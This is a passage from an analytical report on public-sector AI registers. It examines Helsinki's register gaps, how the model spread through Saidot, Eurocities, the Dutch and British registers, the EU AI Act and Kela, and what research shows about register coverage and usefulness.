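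But the city has sensitive duties too. Helsinki is the only Finnish municipality responsible for health care, social services and rescue services, which regional authorities run elsewhere. Its social workers handle child protection, and it took over employment services from the state in 2025. The register has one entry for health and social services, Hester, and none for education (about 15,000 staff) or employment services. Yet FCAI's *Participatory research to improve artificial intelligence based public sector services* reports that in 2021 the city co-hosted a research clinic on how to oversee AI in its vocational education.

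No public evidence shows that Helsinki uses an unlisted AI system in child protection, employment services or schools. Cath and Jansen's charge of omission is therefore unproven here, but the register doesn't contain enough information to refute it. When a department has no entry, outsiders can't tell whether it uses no AI or chose not to list it. This also weakens Floridi's argument about watching, because officials have less to fear from observers who can see only what a department volunteers. Helsinki could fix much of this with little effort by having every department confirm in the register each year that its entries are complete or that it uses no AI.

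## How far did the register model spread, and do such registers work?

Helsinki's register has stayed small, but dozens of governments and cities now keep their own. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 69 active repositories worldwide and a 2025 count of 34 registers in the EU. Helsinki's register came first, but the evidence that it influenced the others is good only for Scotland and a group of European cities, partial for the Netherlands, and weak elsewhere.

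### Saidot and Scotland's register

The register model spread most directly through a commercial supplier. Scotland's AI register runs on the platform that the Helsinki company Saidot supplied to Helsinki and Amsterdam, and Peljto and colleagues note that the register has no independent data schema. Scotland therefore probably adopted much of the two cities' model along with the software.

In 2020, Saidot published a white paper that urged other governments to open AI registers. Saidot's chief executive, Meeri Haataja, who had chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, co-wrote it. The paper's advice was sensible, but Saidot stood to make sales if governments followed it.

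### The standard that nine cities wrote

The register model's best-documented influence came through Eurocities, a network of more than 200 of Europe's larger cities. Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia spent about half a year developing a common data schema for algorithm registers. Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that they worked from the example of Amsterdam and Helsinki.

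According to Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), a set of workshop slides, the group first decided what a register should achieve, which functions it needed for that, and what information those functions depended on. They then wrote the schema and tested it. The resulting Algorithmic Transparency Standard covers basic information, the use case, data, the algorithm and oversight, plus metadata about the entry.

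These are the fields that matter most for accountability, as Peljto and colleagues describe them:

| Field | What the city should describe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data from which the system learned | Required |
| Source data | The data the system uses in operation | Required |
| Data bias | Any biases in the data and how the city compensates for them | Optional |
| Performance monitoring | How the city checks that the system works | Required |
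| Human intervention | How staff can step in | Required |
| Type of use | Whether the system describes, diagnoses, predicts or recommends | Required |
| Objection procedure | How someone can object | Required |

Separating training data from source data is useful because either can have problems. A system trained on ten years of biased inspection reports will probably repeat the bias even if the data it receives today are accurate, so it is odd that the field on bias is the optional one.

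The standard also divides a system's life into seven stages, from planned to retired, so a city can publish an entry before it starts using a system. Another field covers the alternatives the city considered. Both partly address Cath and Jansen's complaint that registers leave out the question of whether a city should use AI for a task at all. They help only if the city publishes the entry before it decides.

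As written, the standard is stricter than the register that helped inspire it. For example, Helsinki's entry for the chatbot Into doesn't describe a formal objection procedure.

The standard itself also has weaknesses. Every field takes free text, so "staff review the results regularly" would fill the box on performance monitoring but tell readers little. Cities have no place to attach a model card, the technical summary in which developers report a model's test results and limits. Some fields are marked "required", but nobody has to use the standard. The slides from March 2023 link to version 0.3.1, the same version Peljto and colleagues examined three years later.

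Adoption looks uneven, even among the cities that wrote the schema. Barcelona planned to open a register in 2023, starting with the systems most likely to worry residents, including a language tool that supports social workers. Brussels had not decided whether it wanted a register. "It might be an algorithm register, it might be something else," an official told Wray (2023) in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*. Rotterdam and Eindhoven now publish in the Dutch national register, which uses a different schema.

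### The Dutch register and Amsterdam's part in it

The Netherlands opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022. Suzie Kewal heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry. In Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government site, she says that Amsterdam's experience with its own register and its work to raise awareness inside the city "served as important inspiration". The ministry involved Amsterdam from the start, and on 1 January 2025 the city merged its register into the national one.

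This is good evidence for Amsterdam's influence but not for Helsinki's. The two cities launched their registers together and used the same supplier, so Helsinki may have contributed indirectly. But the article mentions Helsinki only as Amsterdam's fellow pioneer, and the ministry had its own obvious reason to act, since the childcare benefits scandal had badly damaged trust in government systems.

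Amsterdam's list has since grown much longer than Helsinki's. Amsterdam had 69 entries in the national register on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), while Helsinki had nine in its own register that September. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the Dutch register covers algorithms in general and Helsinki's covers only AI. But Helsinki chose a broad definition of AI, so the difference in scope alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 60 entries.

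### Britain, the EU and Kela

Britain published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Standard in November 2021, 14 months after the Helsinki launch. Public bodies fill in a template and publish it on the government's website. Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) describes two tiers, a short one for general readers and a detailed one for journalists, academics and campaigners. The tiers address a question Helsinki's white paper had left open about how a single entry could serve both a resident and an auditor.

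In 2024, the British government required central departments to use the standard, but through policy, not law. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* argues for a legal duty. The charity had found more than fifty automated tools in the British public sector, many through freedom of information requests, which take far more work than reading a register. Departments can also leave out some information, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* covers how to decide what qualifies.

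Article 71 of the EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but authorities will register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that the public can't see. Mistakes in these areas can be among the most harmful. Peljto and colleagues found no working public database when they looked in February 2026.

The Act's definition of AI may also leave gaps in registration. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that don't count as AI, although Elements of AI teaches regression as a form of machine learning. Peljto and colleagues report a concern that simple scoring formulas and fixed eligibility rules could also escape registration, even when they determine who gets a benefit. None of Helsinki's nine entries looks like a high-risk system, so the EU database would probably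 contain none of them and can't replace a city register, however good it becomes.

The register of Kela, Finland's benefits agency, covers internal work much better than Helsinki's does. Kela lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, which staff use to write and condense texts, and a second assistant that answers their questions about office software. Other entries describe network monitoring, the transcription of customer calls, and the machine translation of customers' documents into Finnish. A person always checks a translation before anyone uses it in a decision.

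Each of Kela's entries is only a few sentences long, so Helsinki could probably list its own staff's writing tools with little effort.

Kela's register is brief, with no fixed fields and no error rates. Kela says every system goes through a data protection and security assessment before use, and an ethical one if needed, but the register doesn't include the results. A mistranslated medical certificate could affect someone's benefit, so it would help to know how often the checkers find serious mistakes. When Kela announced the register, it linked its AI principles to the EU AI Act and did not mention Helsinki.

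### Did governments copy one another?

So Britain, the EU and Kela may have borrowed from Helsinki, but this is unproven. Comparing the registers' fields is one way to look for borrowing. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records and compared the schemas of 14 national registers and two multi-country collections. They reduced the differently named fields to 23 concepts, such as "legal basis" or "human involvement", and noted which concepts each schema included.

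For every pair they then calculated a similarity score:

J = fields in both schemas ÷ fields in at least one of them.

Pairs of registers scored 0.53 on average, with a range from 0.21 to 0.85. For comparison, two registers with ten fields each that share seven of their 13 distinct fields would score 7/13, or 0.54. Every register had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most also had fields for a description, the type of technology and the stage of use. The other fields varied a great deal.

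If governments were copying whatever model was current, registers that opened at about the same time should resemble each other more. Pairs that opened within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs further apart. When Das and Guha randomly shuffled the opening dates among the registers many times, about 18% of the shuffles produced a gap at least that large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

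This result is weaker evidence against Helsinki's influence than it may seem. The sample excludes city registers, so the study didn't compare the national schemas with Helsinki's or Amsterdam's. If every government had borrowed a little from the two cities, early and late registers might resemble one another equally, and the test would miss that borrowing. Sixteen schemas may also be too few to detect a modest effect. Das and Guha warn that similar schemas can't prove borrowing, because governments facing the same task may well choose the same obvious fields.

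The findings on content are more useful. Only the US inventory has a field for appeals, only the Dutch and US ones have a field for risks, and only the French and Dutch ones cover a system's legal basis. The Eurocities standard requires a field on objections, which puts it well ahead of most governments on this point.

Longer forms are not always filled in completely, though. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 concepts, but agencies fill in only about 55% of the fields on average, while Argentina's covers five and is complete. A typical US record still contains between 11 and 12 completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one, so comparing completion rates alone favors governments with fewer fields.

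### How much is missing?

Helsinki's register may be incomplete, which limits its usefulness however good the entries are. "We don't know if we have registered entirely all our algorithms," Pasi Rautio, the city's project lead, says in Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data?* (2023), citing the city's almost 40,000 employees and doubts about what counts as AI. The city had set up specialist teams for AI and data so that staff starting an AI project would be likely to involve people who knew about the register. That should help with new projects, but less with software that a department bought years ago or AI features that a supplier adds in an update.

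Rautio's remark is hard to reconcile with the city's description of the register as a window to all the AI systems it uses. It also makes an innocent explanation for the short list more plausible, which is that a department may leave a system out because no one there thinks of it as AI.

The Netherlands offers the best evidence on coverage because its register is large and its statistics are public. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher at Utrecht University, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, according to Peljto and colleagues. By June 2026, however, more than half of the 342 municipalities had published at least one entry, and the total number of entries had grown by 40% in 11 months, from 1,034 to 1,450.

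The Algorithm Register listed 41 entries as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful algorithms", together almost half of the total. This is evidence against Cath and Jansen's prediction that voluntary registers would fill up with harmless systems.

The Dutch register still has large gaps. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined but published nothing, and only two of the 25 regional health services had any entries. Das and Guha compared the register with Public Sector Tech Watch, one of the two multi-country collections in their study, and could match only nine of its 168 Dutch records to an entry in the register. Two lists of the same country's public-sector AI should overlap more than that if either were close to complete. The other 159 systems aren't necessarily missing, since some may be listed under different names or fall outside the register's scope.

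Dutch campaigners want the state to make registration compulsory. In Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), civil society groups called the government's promise of a complete register by 2025 unachievable. They said public bodies lacked knowledge of their own algorithms and looked to one another for leadership. Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025) reported poor inventories in the ten largest municipalities. A draft law put out for consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl would create a duty to publish.

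A legal duty to disclose would stop municipalities from staying silent and give auditors a rule to enforce. But a municipality that does not know what software it owns would still have to find out. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government but only three had mandatory repositories, so there is little experience yet of how well such mandates work.

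Germany shows how a voluntary register can drift from its purpose. The federal government's register, whose name translates as "marketplace of AI opportunities", opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it had 115, plus 205 at various stages of planning or shutdown. Peljto and colleagues audited it from the outside, using a checklist drawn from a proposal for a better national register, and concluded that it mainly helps public bodies exchange ideas with one another.

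Some of the faults they counted are trivial, such as a missing logo, but others are serious. The register's fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation. It had no entries from the federal police or the Federal Criminal Police Office, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. Readers can't attach feedback to an entry, even to report a mistake.

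### Who uses registers, and do they change behaviour?

Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether registers work. She interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents. The interviewees included officials who build registers and the oversight authorities and watchdog groups best placed to use them. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful at the time, and public organisations disclosed information selectively. According to Peljto and colleagues, only 5% of the entries in her study included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights.

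One reason is that nobody has settled whom a register is for. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), an earlier presentation of the research, quotes an interviewee who remembered a clear aim, which was to let citizens check for unlawful discrimination. That aim had since become a general wish for more transparency, so vague that the interviewee could no longer say what information it called for. Another interviewee thought it useful just to know whether an organisation was running algorithms at all.

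Rotterdam, which helped write the Eurocities standard, had the same problem. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper about the city's register, reports that the local Court of Auditors could not tell whom the register was meant to inform. It was too technical for residents and not technical enough for experts. The paper proposes using entries to direct each reader to fuller documents elsewhere in the organisation. That seems better than making every entry longer, provided the documents exist and the public can open them.

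Nieuwenhuizen is more hopeful about how registers affect the officials who fill them in. To complete an entry, officials have to find the system, classify its risks, gather the documentation and get it through a review. Someone also has to ask what the legal basis is and whether the organisation should be using the system. She therefore calls registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations, though not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. This gives some support to Floridi's argument that a register could improve a city's conduct even if nobody read it.

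The support is limited, since Nieuwenhuizen describes the disciplining effect as potential and her evidence comes from interviews in a single country, some with officials who have reason to think well of their own registers. Interviewees also described the opposite, where an organisation wants a register but won't pay for its upkeep, and the entries become "a kind of token gesture", as one put it. Helsinki's outdated text about a closed chatbot is a mild example.

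According to Digital Government, the Dutch interior ministry has asked the government's Audit Service to find out how organisations experience publishing and how consistently they complete their entries. Counting the systems that organisations changed or abandoned while preparing an entry would be more revealing, because if registration makes officials think harder, they should drop some systems before registering them.
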